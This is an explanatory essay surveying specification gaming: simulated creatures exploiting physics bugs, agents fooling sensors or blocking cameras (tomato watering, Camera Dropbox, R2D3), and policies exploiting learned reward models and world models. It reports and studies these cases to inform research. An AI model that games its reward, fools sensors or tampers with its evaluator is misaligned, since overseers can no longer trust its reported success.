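Agents can also exploit how they are scored when the physics is correct. In another of Sims's early results, creatures selected for speed on land grew tall and rigid and fell over, sometimes adding a somersault. The simulator's physics was correct, since a real tower also picks up speed when it falls. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

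| Case | What the score recorded | What happened in the simulation | Would real physics allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling towers | High speed on land | The body moved at that speed | Yes |
| Twitching swimmers | High speed in water | The body moved at that speed | No |
| Vibrating soft robots | A long distance | The body covered that distance | No |
| Aircraft brakes, 2018 account | A gentle stop | The brakes applied an enormous force | No |
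| Aircraft brakes, 2002 account | A perfect stop | Unclear | No |
| Stacked carbon atoms | Very low energy | All the atoms were at one point | No |

In the 2018 account of the brakes, the score was wrong even about the simulated landing, because the programs produced a huge force that was scored as zero. An accurate reading of the force would have removed the reward. This case is therefore more like a fooled sensor than like the swimmers, even though it depended on a bug in a physics simulator.

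The record of the false landing was also inconsistent. An aircraft weighing 25,000 kilograms and travelling at 80 metres per second has 80 million joules of kinetic energy. To stop it in 335 metres, the brakes must apply an average force of about 239 kilonewtons. A record that shows the aircraft stopping safely under no force cannot be right, and a programmer could write a check for this without knowing about overflow. The same kind of check would have caught the swimmers, which had more energy than their muscles had supplied.

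The 2002 account is harder to classify. Almost any calculation that uses not-a-number gives not-a-number again, so it tends to spread. If it reached the aircraft's speed, the simulated aircraft was neither moving nor stopped, and there was no simulated landing to score correctly or incorrectly. The only outcome to consider would then be what such a program would do to a real aircraft.

The carbon search also has no separate event. The physicists' model was both the simulated physics and the score, so an error in one was an error in the other. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a badly specified fitness function rather than a bug, but either label seems fair.

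### Exploits without aims

Sims's creatures could sense the angles of their joints, and some could also sense contact or the direction of a light. They could not sense their fitness, just as the simulated Lego arm's policy did not receive its reward. Selection favoured speed and, while the error lasted, fast twitching and the free energy that came with it. Nothing in the record suggests that any creature represented speed, twitching or free energy, let alone aimed at them.

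The soft robots are a clearer example. Cheney and colleagues describe no sensors or controller, only voxels that pulse at a rhythm fixed in advance. The exploit was in the shape of the body. A robot that receives no information about the floor cannot be trying to sink into it. An ingenious exploit is therefore weak evidence of an ingenious agent, because the ingenuity may come entirely from the search that produced the agent.

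The hide-and-seek agents are better candidates for having aims, because they were neural networks that observed the boxes and the other players and adjusted their behavior accordingly. But they had no way to know that riding a box relied on an error in the simulator. To recognize the error, they would have had to compare the simulated world with the one its designers intended. They had only encountered the simulated world, so they had no reason to treat riding a box as odder than climbing a ramp.

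Repairing the simulator does not reveal what the earlier creatures were tracking, just as the white lines did not reveal what the robot hand was tracking. To find out, someone would have had to put the twitching swimmers in the corrected water without letting them evolve further. Even that test might reveal little, since a body that evolved for twitching may be unable to swim any other way.

### How far to trust the anecdotes

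Most of this evidence comes from a single collection. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. We can't estimate from these numbers how often evolution exploits a simulator, because nobody counted the experiments that ran without such trouble.

People send in funny stories and not uneventful ones, which makes exploits seem more common than they are. But exploits may also be undercounted, because one that looks like an ordinary good result may never be noticed, and researchers often fix the ones they do notice without publishing them. Feldt quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley as saying that such bugs "are never reported in any publication".

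The details also deserve some caution. The accounts are firsthand, but some describe events from more than twenty years earlier. Feldt's two versions disagree about the central fault and about the setting, with the aircraft landing on a carrier in the 2018 account and on a runway in the 1998 paper. But one well-described case is enough to show that selection can turn a simulator's error into a way of moving, and the energy calculations show that this needs no mysterious explanation.

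### Does this matter outside a simulator?

One objection is that a system working in the real world has no simulator to exploit. Real water doesn't supply free energy. If someone built one of the vibrating soft robots, it would presumably shake and stay roughly where it was. The designer would have wasted some money, but the robot would not have exploited anything.

Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection after describing a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They reply that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it. In their example, the designers of a traffic management system might assume that its routing software has no bugs or security holes, but a capable agent could find some. Designers can make such an assumption without stating it or even thinking of it, and they are more likely to make these mistakes as tasks become too complex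 to consider in full.

The reply is right about the designers' mistake, but the consequences differ. An exploit of simulated physics stops working when the agent leaves the simulator, while an exploit of real traffic software works in the real world until someone fixes the flaw. If anything, that makes the traffic case more serious than the walker, but it is hypothetical, and we can't tell from the walker how likely it is.

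A student competition from 1997 comes closer to a real example. Lehman and colleagues describe a class at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. One program, an evolved neural network, could name squares very far from the centre. It evolved to open with an extremely distant move, which won many games. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to expand their model of the board to include the new square, and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The game involved no simulated physics, and the crashes were real. They happened because the other students had assumed that the board would stay a manageable size.

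## What happens in experiments where an agent can fool a sensor?

The crashed programs, the twitching swimmers and the hovering hand all surprised the people running the experiments, so nobody had arranged to record the real result alongside the measured one. Researchers have since studied simulated tasks in which an agent can fool a sensor. They usually add the fault deliberately, so they can record both results in every episode and train a second agent on the real result for comparison.

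### What counts as tampering

Everitt and colleagues define tampering for a reward function that can't see the world directly and receives an observation instead. They write the observation as

O = O(S; Θ),

where S is the state of the world and Θ describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation. If the task is to collect diamonds, those features include where the diamonds are. Designers expect the relationship to vary somewhat. A robot with a camera on its head changes the view whenever it turns its head, and nobody would object. The agent tampers with the reward function's input if it changes the relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". One of their hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

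A definition of tampering has to mention the features that matter for the task, because an agent can fool a sensor without interfering with the sensor itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could put a picture in front of the camera. The camera would still show whatever was in front of it, so its relationship to the whole state of the world, including the picture, would be the same as before. But its relationship to the diamonds would have changed, because someone could now take away a real diamond without changing the image. The lamp beside the thermostat worked the same way.

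A drawback of this definition is that someone has to decide which features matter and how much variation is acceptable. Like the definition of deceptive inflation, it does not refer to the agent's beliefs or aims.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward is the number of diamonds that the agent's camera shows in a goal area, and the camera covers only four tiles. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the camera's view. The agent would get the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. They used the grid to work out when tampering would benefit the agent, and didn't train an agent on it.

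In this example, the agent and the reward function share a camera, so each fake diamond covers a tile that the agent may need to see. That gives the agent some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could fool it without losing any information.

### Sensors that feed the reward

In the tomato watering gridworld, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, a false reading earns reward directly. The agent waters tomatoes, which dry out at random. The garden also contains a bucket that makes every cell look to the agent like a watered tomato. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, while a separate tally counts those that are actually watered.

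Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used this garden as one of several tests of a safeguard. They first trained agents in a version without the bucket and then added it. A standard agent learned to exploit the bucket. This raised its observed return, the total reward used in training, but lowered its true performance. For comparison, they used the same algorithm to train another agent on the true reward, so it got no reward for using the bucket. They did 10 training runs with different random seeds and published the results as curves, without a table of final values.

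Before the bucket was added, the number of watered tomatoes rose and fell with the number that looked watered, so training favoured both. The bucket let the agent make tomatoes look watered without watering them, and training then favoured how they looked. The bucket also distorted the agent's own view of the garden, which should have been a disadvantage according to Everitt and colleagues' argument about shared cameras. The disadvantage was presumably small because an agent that stays at the bucket has nothing more to find out.

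When an experience brings a surprising reward, the safeguard trains two temporary copies of the agent, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of what is rewarding, and discards the experience if learning from it leads to a lower score. In tomato watering, the safeguard worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave the program a model of the garden that tracked the real tomatoes. Without that model, the scores would have relied on the same false view that produced the reward.

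Everitt and colleagues discuss a related remedy, proposed by Bill Hibbard in 2012, in which the reward depends on the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. This can work in their diamond grid because a fifth fake diamond clears all the fakes from the lens. The agent may then see the real tiles again, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model trained to predict the agent's future views. If the view could never clear, the real diamonds would not affect anything the model had to predict.

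Opryshko and colleagues also tested two simulated runners, a four-legged figure called Ant and a flat, two-legged one called HalfCheetah. Both normally earn reward mainly for moving forwards quickly. The researchers added a bonus that imitated a faulty speed sensor.

| | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Fault imitated | Hard impacts overload a motion sensor, which then reads too high | An optical sensor gets too close to the ground and reads too high |
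| Conditions | Contact force above 400 and forward speed above 3.5 | Front tip below a height of −0.23 and forward speed above 6 |
| Bonus | 10 times the contact force | 1 point for each millimetre of the tip's height below zero |
| Smallest bonus in one step | About 4,000 | About 230 |
| Normal reward for speed at the threshold | About 3.5 | About 6 |

The last two rows follow from the conditions, assuming heights are in metres and the normal reward for speed equals the speed, as in the simulator's standard settings.

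The standard agents also learned to exploit these faults. The Ant's true performance, which leaves out the bonus, ended up lower than the comparison agent's. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing hard impacts is a brittle strategy that doesn't lead to a stable gait. With the safeguard on, both runners performed about as well as the agents trained on the true reward. The safeguard works by removing experiences from training, so this result supports the view that rewards from the fault caused the problem.

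A program, rather than a simulated speed sensor, checks the conditions and adds the bonus to the reward. The bonuses are also far larger than a realistic reading error would produce. A sensor that overstated the Ant's speed by half would add about 1.75 at the threshold, not 4,000. The experiment therefore shows how training responds to a fault that adds a very large reward, but a modest fault might not have changed how the Ant runs.

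Both faults required high speed, so random movement was unlikely to trigger them, and an agent could only find them by first becoming good at running. In a third task, the standard agent also found an exploit by doing what the designers wanted, although this exploit was a reward button instead of a sensor. A robot arm has to bring its tip to a target that moves between episodes, and it earns an extra 50 points if the tip stays in one small region for 15 steps in a row. The agent consistently discovered this bonus when the target happened to fall inside the region.

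### Sensors that open the way to a reward

Sometimes a sensor has no direct effect on the reward but controls whether the agent can reach it. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (Gulcehre, Paine et al., 2019) describes R2D3, a DeepMind agent that learns partly from recordings of people. One of its eight tasks was set in a simulated room with a door, two loose blocks and a sensor on the wall. The door stayed open only while a block touched the sensor. A large apple in the next room gave the reward and ended the episode. The designers meant the agent to stack the blocks so that one would rest against the sensor while the agent went through the door.

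Three people recorded about 100 demonstrations, stacking the blocks as intended in every one. R2D3 instead found a bug. If it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active even when the block was no longer touching it. The agent could then walk through the door and collect the apple.

The bug was in a simulated world, but it counts as a fooled sensor by the repair test because an accurate contact sensor would have fixed the fault without any change to the simulated physics.

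R2D3 could depart from the demonstrations because it didn't have to imitate them. The learning algorithm treated them as extra examples of actions that led to reward. In the setting that worked best on this task, only about 1 in 256 training examples came from people, and the rest from the agent's own attempts. But without the demonstrations, the same agent earned no positive reward on any of the eight tasks. In two of the other tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues found that the demonstrations led the agent to spend more time on the relevant objects. A similar effect probably brought it to the wall sensor with a block in its hand, a good position for discovering the bug.

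Once the agent had found the trick, training would also have favored it if it was faster than stacking. R2D3 discounted future reward by a factor of 0.997 per step, so an apple 200 steps away counted for 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 55%, of its value, and an apple 100 steps away for about 74%. If pressing the block saved 100 steps over stacking, the same apple would be worth about a third more at the start of the episode. These step counts are invented for illustration. The trick may also simply have been easier to discover.

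Gulcehre and colleagues trained the agent five times on this task, and it learned to get the apple in only one run, so the evidence for this case is thin in that respect. After fixing the bug, they confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the blocks, but they don't say how many runs succeeded. Like the white lines in the robot hand's scene, the fix doesn't show what the earlier policy was tracking.

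Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a similar fault into the Camera Dropbox experiment in *MONA*. An agent moves around a grid with two boxes and a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The designers want it to push in one box. But if it uses one box to block the camera's view, the episode continues after the other box goes in, and the agent can then push in the blocking box too.

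An intended route of n steps earns 1 − 0.01n, and a route of m steps with the camera blocked earns 2 − 0.01m. Blocking the camera therefore earns more whenever m − n is less than 100. For example, an intended route of 10 steps would earn 0.90, while a route of 40 steps with the camera blocked would earn 1.60.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy with value iteration, a method that works backwards from later rewards to find the best action in each situation. They varied the planning horizon, the number of steps of reward the calculation counts. With a horizon of one step, the agent chose each action for its immediate reward plus a score for how useful the action seemed for the future. They derived this score from a policy that behaved as intended. This agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. With a longer horizon, the agent learned to block the camera.

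An agent that ignores later rewards has no reason to block the camera unless the usefulness score encourages doing so, because moving a box in front of it loses 0.01 reward per step and gains nothing until later. The horizon test is therefore good evidence that blocking the camera was a means to the second box. But the program calculated this policy from the grid's known rules and rewards, so the result is weak evidence about what a neural network would represent if it learned the same trick by trial and error.

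### When a reading is only a means

The table compares what the agents obtained.

| Case | What the fooled sensor did | What earned the reward | Did it really happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato watering | Supplied the reward's input | Tomatoes that looked watered | They looked watered, but weren't |
| Ant and HalfCheetah | Added a bonus, as an imitation of a false speed reading | Speed and the bonus | They moved fast, but the bonus credited speed they didn't have |
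| R2D3's wall sensor | Kept a door open | Collecting an apple | Yes |
| Camera Dropbox | Failed to end the episode | Boxes in the hole | Yes, twice |

In tomato watering, the false view was enough to earn reward, so the agent could neglect the real tomatoes. R2D3, however, had to reach the apple to earn reward, and a policy that kept the wall sensor active but never left the room would have earned nothing. The behaviour might have been tracking the apple, the reward or a place in the next room, with the sensor's reading at most a means to one of these. The network might also have learned a sequence of movements without representing the sensor at all.

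R2D3's network received its previous reward as an input, unlike the policy of the simulated Lego arm. That input could hardly have guided the agent in this task, because the only positive reward came with the apple, when the episode was already over.

Supplying a reward and making it reachable differ less inside the learning algorithm. R2D3 learned to estimate how much reward would follow each action. An open door usually led to an apple, so actions that opened the door got high estimates even though they earned no reward themselves. Training therefore favoured activating the sensor as a step towards the apple. A policy could keep activating the sensor in a room where the door was already open and the sensor made no difference. Gulcehre and colleagues don't report testing this.

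Farquhar and colleagues describe Camera Dropbox as a case of tampering with the reward mechanism. That description has some merit, because the designers relied on the camera to limit the agent to one reward. But by Everitt and colleagues' definition, blocking the camera isn't input tampering, since the reward function counted the boxes correctly and never used the camera's view.

This affects how designers could repair the task. In tomato watering, the reward function must receive accurate information about the tomatoes. In Camera Dropbox, it already receives accurate information about the boxes, so the designers could leave the camera as it is and stop rewarding the agent for the second box. Neither repair would work for R2D3, where the agent collected one real apple and received the correct reward for it. The designers had to fix the sensor because they wanted to test whether the agent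 could stack blocks.

### Signals that an agent can fill itself

If an agent satisfies a sensor and neglects its task, that doesn't prove it was pursuing the sensor's reading. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small grid where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Each agent was rewarded for reaching the goal and also had three simulated needs, relieved by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew over time.

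The total drive, D, was the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent earned reward whenever D fell. It lost reward when D rose. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The starting drive D₀ is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, and D can't go below zero, so an agent can't earn more than 0.75 per episode by relieving its needs.

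Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Metoyer classes this as input tampering. The reward function takes the needs as input, and the action lowers them without the exploring, grasping or opening they were meant to encourage. Across four training settings, agents without the reset action learned to solve the task reliably in 71 of 80 runs, but agents with it did so in only 2 of 80. In a second task, the number fell from 20 of 20 to none.

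The next table shows the results for one of the four settings, with 20 runs in each row.

| What the agent was trained with | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for the goal only | 11 |
| Goal and needs, no reset action | 20 |
| Goal and needs, free reset | 1 |
| Goal and needs, reset costing 0.01 | 3 |
| Goal and needs, reset costing 0.1 | 20 |
| Goal and needs, reset costing 1 | 20 |

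The agents would have received more reward by also solving the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that an agent that used the reset and also reached the goal could get at least 1.46 on every one. The trained agents got only about 0.7, so the results don't show that they chose easy satisfaction over work.

The agents didn't press the reset action especially often, either. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on about 14% of steps. In the four settings, the typical rates late in training were 6%, 10%, 19% and 27%. The agents' choices were also close to random overall. Metoyer's cautious summary is that the algorithm failed to learn the task, while the rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

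Metoyer suggests an explanation but hasn't tested it. In an episode of 640 steps, an agent acting at random would press the reset about 91 times, which would keep its needs low and earn most of the possible 0.75. The frequent small rewards for relief might then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. If this is right, the needs stayed low mainly because that was easy to do by accident. A high reading isn't evidence that behaviour follows it unless the reading is higher than unguided behaviour would produce. Metoyer did not measure how much relief a random agent earns.

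A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), tested whether a better choice of needs would prevent the problem. Metoyer used a program to search for a set of needs that helped agents learn in tasks without a reset action. When Metoyer added the action to one of those tasks, the number of runs that solved it fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Late in training, the agents chose the reset action on 7.9% of steps, again less than chance. The search couldn't select for resistance to the reset action because the tasks it used didn't include one.

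Metoyer's results also suggest some caution in interpreting the Ant result. The Ant's true performance was lower than the comparison agent's, but a large, irregular bonus might have disrupted its learning as well as giving it something else to pursue. We can't tell from the published curves how much each effect contributed to the lower performance.

### What a built-in fault can show

When researchers build a fault into a task, they know that it exists, that an agent can reach it, and roughly how much reward it gives, so such tasks are good for showing that an agent can find an exploit through training and keep using it. The runners are a useful example because random movement was unlikely to reveal their faults. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did with the planning horizon and Metoyer did with the penalty for a reset. Everitt and colleagues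 point to REALab, a framework that Ramana Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, for testing agents where tampering is possible.

These experiments can't show how often such faults arise when nobody plans them. Opryshko and colleagues chose the force at which the Ant's bonus began. If they had set it higher than any gait could produce, no agent would have earned the bonus, and if they had set it low enough, ordinary running would have earned it. A count of successful exploits would therefore mostly reflect their choice of threshold. An engineer couldn't use it to judge how likely a real motion sensor is to fail in this way, or whether the error would be large enough to matter.

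The wall sensor bug in the R2D3 experiments is the only unplanned fault among these cases. It appeared in one of eight tasks, but one in eight isn't a reliable estimate of how common such faults are. Four of the five runs in that task never learned to get the apple, so the bug could easily have gone unnoticed. Other tasks might have contained bugs that no agent found.

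## What happens when the evaluator or the simulator is itself a learned model?

Opryshko and colleagues deliberately programmed faults into their runners' reward, but a learned evaluator or simulator has faults that nobody chose. It is a neural network fitted to examples, and it produces an answer for any input, even one unlike all its examples, where training never corrected it. Researchers can often record its answers alongside the actual outcomes, such as a game's true score or a physical robot's results.

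### Why optimisation finds the errors

An evaluator that is right on average can still lead a search to a poor behaviour, because the search keeps whatever scores highest. Suppose an evaluator was trained on many examples of ten behaviours. Each is truly worth 0.8, and the evaluator's error on them is typically 0.02. The remaining behaviours are all worth 0 and are unlike anything in the training data. The evaluator's error on those is typically 0.3, and its scores are too low as often as too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score among the ten familiar behaviours is about 0.83. The highest score among the unfamiliar ones depends on how many the search tries.

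| Unfamiliar behaviours tried | Typical highest score | True worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0 |

A search that tries 100 unfamiliar behaviours will usually still pick a good one, but if it tries 1,000, it will usually pick a worthless one. Testing the evaluator on familiar behaviours would not reveal this problem.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy gradually instead of picking from a list, but each update also pushes towards higher scores, and the policy can drift away from the situations in the examples. Learned simulators also use each prediction as the starting point for the next. *WoVR* (2026), a paper on training robot policies inside such simulators, warns that the errors accumulate and that a policy can exploit them. If each step had a 1% chance of going wrong, only 37% of 100-step predictions would stay right throughout.

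*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) what it earns in the learned one. The learned model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that anyone who trusted the model would pick the worse policy. The paper proves that such a pair always exists when the available policies include every rule that can change from one time step to the next. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy earns the same in one of the two environments. The theorem doesn't say that training will find the pair, or that the loss will be large.

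### A classifier that a robot arm fooled

In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, Singh (2019) describes a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The reward was the probability of success estimated by a classifier, a network that learns to tell pictures of the finished task from pictures of failures. The arm learned to move in what Singh calls "a peculiar way", and the estimate reached 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. Singh's explanation is that the classifier's training pictures had not included this kind of failure. The post doesn't say whether the arm was physical or simulated, or how many training runs ended this way.

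Singh describes two ways to supply the missing examples of failure. One, called VICE, alternates between training the policy and retraining the classifier, and treats every image the policy produces as a failure. A pose that fools the classifier therefore soon becomes one of those examples. But the method also labels the robot's real successes as failures, and it needs thousands of images of success to start with.

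In the other method, RAQ, the program picks a small number of images from the robot's own experience that the classifier rates as most likely to be successes, and a person says whether each one shows a success. This uses the person's time efficiently, because a false success can earn a high reward only if the classifier rates it highly.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the paper behind the post, combined the two methods and tested the result on a physical robot. The combined method needed about 80 pictures of success, 25 to 75 questions and one to four hours of practice. Each method got ten trials on each of three tasks.

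| Method | Push a mug onto a coaster | Drape a cloth over a box | Put a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with questions (RAQ) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE, no questions | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding questions to VICE raised success from zero to ten out of ten trials on the pushing task, and from six to ten on the bookshelf task. Questions without VICE were not enough for the bookshelf task. Ten trials is a small sample, but differences this large are unlikely to be luck.

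The table can't show how many of the failures involved a fooled classifier. A policy that scores 0% may have found a pose that the classifier mistakes for success, or it may have learned nothing because the reward gave it too little guidance. A researcher needs both the classifier's rating and the real result to tell these apart.

### Reward models that stopped learning

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), reports both quantities. They trained agents on nine Atari games using reward models fitted to choices between short clips, the same method used for the robot hand. In most experiments, a program chose the clip with the higher game score, with a penalty for ending the game. Because these choices followed the score closely, any divergence between predicted reward and score was most likely due to an error in the reward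 model.

Normally the reward model kept learning from clips of the agent's latest play, with up to 6,800 labels in all. Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward models had kept learning, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier.

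The agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The published curves, one run per game, show predicted reward climbing while the true score collapsed. The score dropped when the agents learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model. Since the predicted reward was rising, the agents had not simply failed to learn, a possibility that the classifier table leaves open.

A plausible reason is that the frozen model's labels covered situations its original agent had met, and the new agent met different ones. When the reward model keeps learning, a loophole closes soon after the agent starts to use it often, because the annotator sees clips of the bad play and gives them low marks. Ibarz and colleagues still saw scores fall while predicted reward rose under this procedure, especially when some labels were wrong, but only temporarily.

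Fresh labels correct the reward model but not the judgment of whoever provides them. When people chose between clips, they tended to prefer those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Agents trained on those choices could get trapped in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

### A game in which the monsters stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) replaced the environment, rather than the judge, with a learned model. They used a game based on Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

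They built the learned copy in stages:

1. A program played 10,000 games at random and recorded them.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. Another network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from what had happened so far and the player's action.
4. An evolutionary search adjusted a small controller of 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, without using the real one.

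In early experiments, some controllers moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving. This is a simulator exploit under the repair test. The player did survive in the learned game, so a more accurate survival counter would have changed nothing.

Random players survive about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained little of what a skilled player would see. Ha and Schmidhuber also point out that the controller received the prediction network's internal state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The search could therefore find movements that changed this state in the controller's favour, whether or not they would work in the real game.

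The prediction network gives a range of possible next moments, and the program draws one at random. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. In the usual form of this method, the program raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose the network gives a 2% chance at each step that a monster fires. Over 2,100 steps, that means about 42 fireballs at a temperature of 1, fewer than one at 0.5, practically none at 0.1, and about 100 at 1.3. The real network's probabilities change from moment to moment.

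Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in the real game without further training. Each real-game average is over 100 games, and the figure after ± shows how much individual games varied.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
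| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

The controller with the best score in the learned game did worst in the real one. Someone who saw only the learned game would have chosen a temperature of 0.10. Tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was best.

The top row is a poor example of an exploit, though, because at that temperature monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored close to the maximum, so the search had very little to select on and produced one that played about as well as chance. Raising the temperature helped partly because it brought the fireballs back, so controllers that dodged scored higher.

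More randomness also makes a real exploit less reliable. A trick for extinguishing fireballs depends on the network making a specific wrong prediction after a certain movement. If the program sometimes draws a different outcome, the trick sometimes fails and its average score drops. Dodging is less affected because it doesn't depend on one exact sequence of predictions. But with the randomness set to 1.30, the fireballs were so unpredictable that the controller learned a more cautious and less successful way to play.

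For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggest a more direct remedy in which the controller plays the real game, those recordings are added to the training data, and the process repeats. Robot researchers have taken up the idea. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that feeds the updated policy's attempts back into its learned simulator, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches.

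### Robots with learned judges and learned worlds

Experiments that change only the training data offer the best test of whether missing examples cause these errors. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict video of a robot arm handling objects. Some learned from six hours of human demonstrations, which mostly succeed, and others from six hours of the robot's own unsupervised play, which includes many failures. On a standard measure of image error, the two groups were almost equal for successful actions, at 0.084 with demonstrations and 0.082 with play. For missed grasps, the errors were 0.080 with demonstrations and 0.066 with play. The models trained on demonstrations often showed the robot succeeding when it had failed, which Yin and colleagues call "hallucinated success".

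They then trained policies inside the video models. In the model built from demonstrations, training became unstable as the policies exploited failures that the model wrongly counted as successes, and real-world success fell. In a model built from play data, training raised real-world success rates by up to 65%. This comparison is less controlled than the one for prediction, because the play data had grown to 30 hours.

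A learned simulator can overstate success even before anyone trains a policy in it. *DreamTrue* (2026) ran the recorded actions of existing robot policies through video models and compared the apparent success rate with the true one in a conventional simulator. For an ordinary video model, the line of best fit was

apparent success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087.

A policy that succeeded 20% of the time would appear to succeed about 27% of the time, while the estimate for one that always succeeded would be nearly correct. The average error over 24 conditions was 12.9 percentage points, and training the model further on the effects of alternative actions cut it to 7.1.

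Correcting a learned simulator can also improve the policies trained in it. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), policies trained in a video model succeeded in 46.0% of 200 real trials, while policies trained in a repaired version succeeded in 76.5% of 200. The operator didn't know which policy was running. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports a gain of 12 percentage points from a similar correction. Neither paper reports these policies' success rates inside the video models, so the size of the original gap between simulated and real performance is unknown.

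Models that judge robots from video score some failures too high and some successes too low. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics. The model gave five out of five to a robot that was holding a toy monkey above a towel and had not clearly put it down, but only two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. Training on these scores reinforces the false success and discourages the real one.

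*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges as the only source of reward on 40 tasks, with robots that began by moving at random. With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro on only five. Both are general-purpose models from 2025. In most of the failures, the judge predicted high progress while the robot's true success was low. A judge trained for the purpose led to the same success rate on 24 tasks, and when robots failed, it more often correctly rated them as unsuccessful. Policies fooled a version trained only on expert performances much more often, because it gave inflated scores to scenes that merely looked close to success.

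### When the true result improves too

Predicted reward and true success don't have to move in opposite directions. In the drawer task from *CriticHack*, the robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. The next table gives the average score from Robometer, the learned judge, alongside the actual outcomes.

| Policy | Robometer's score | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
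|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.32 | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 0.46 | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on the true result | 0.38 | 31.1% | 15.7% |

Training on Robometer's score raised that score more than twice as much as training on the true result did, but produced no more real successes. The score and the success rate both rose, so an engineer watching only those two measures would not have noticed the problem. The usual test of a judge's accuracy, which compares a random success with a random failure, would not have revealed it either, because Robometer ranked the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time.

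*CriticHack* explains this with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the original policy. The new share of an outcome is

p_new = p_old × (average of e^(r/β) for that outcome) / (average of e^(r/β) for all outcomes),

where r is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the outcomes it competes with. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The overall average was 0.32, which means that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18.

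A rough calculation from these averages, with β set to 0.5 to fit the results, gives 30% successes, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 47% other failures, compared with measured shares of 27%, 25% and 48% after training. Training turned some low-scoring failures into successes and others into wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored the successes slightly higher.

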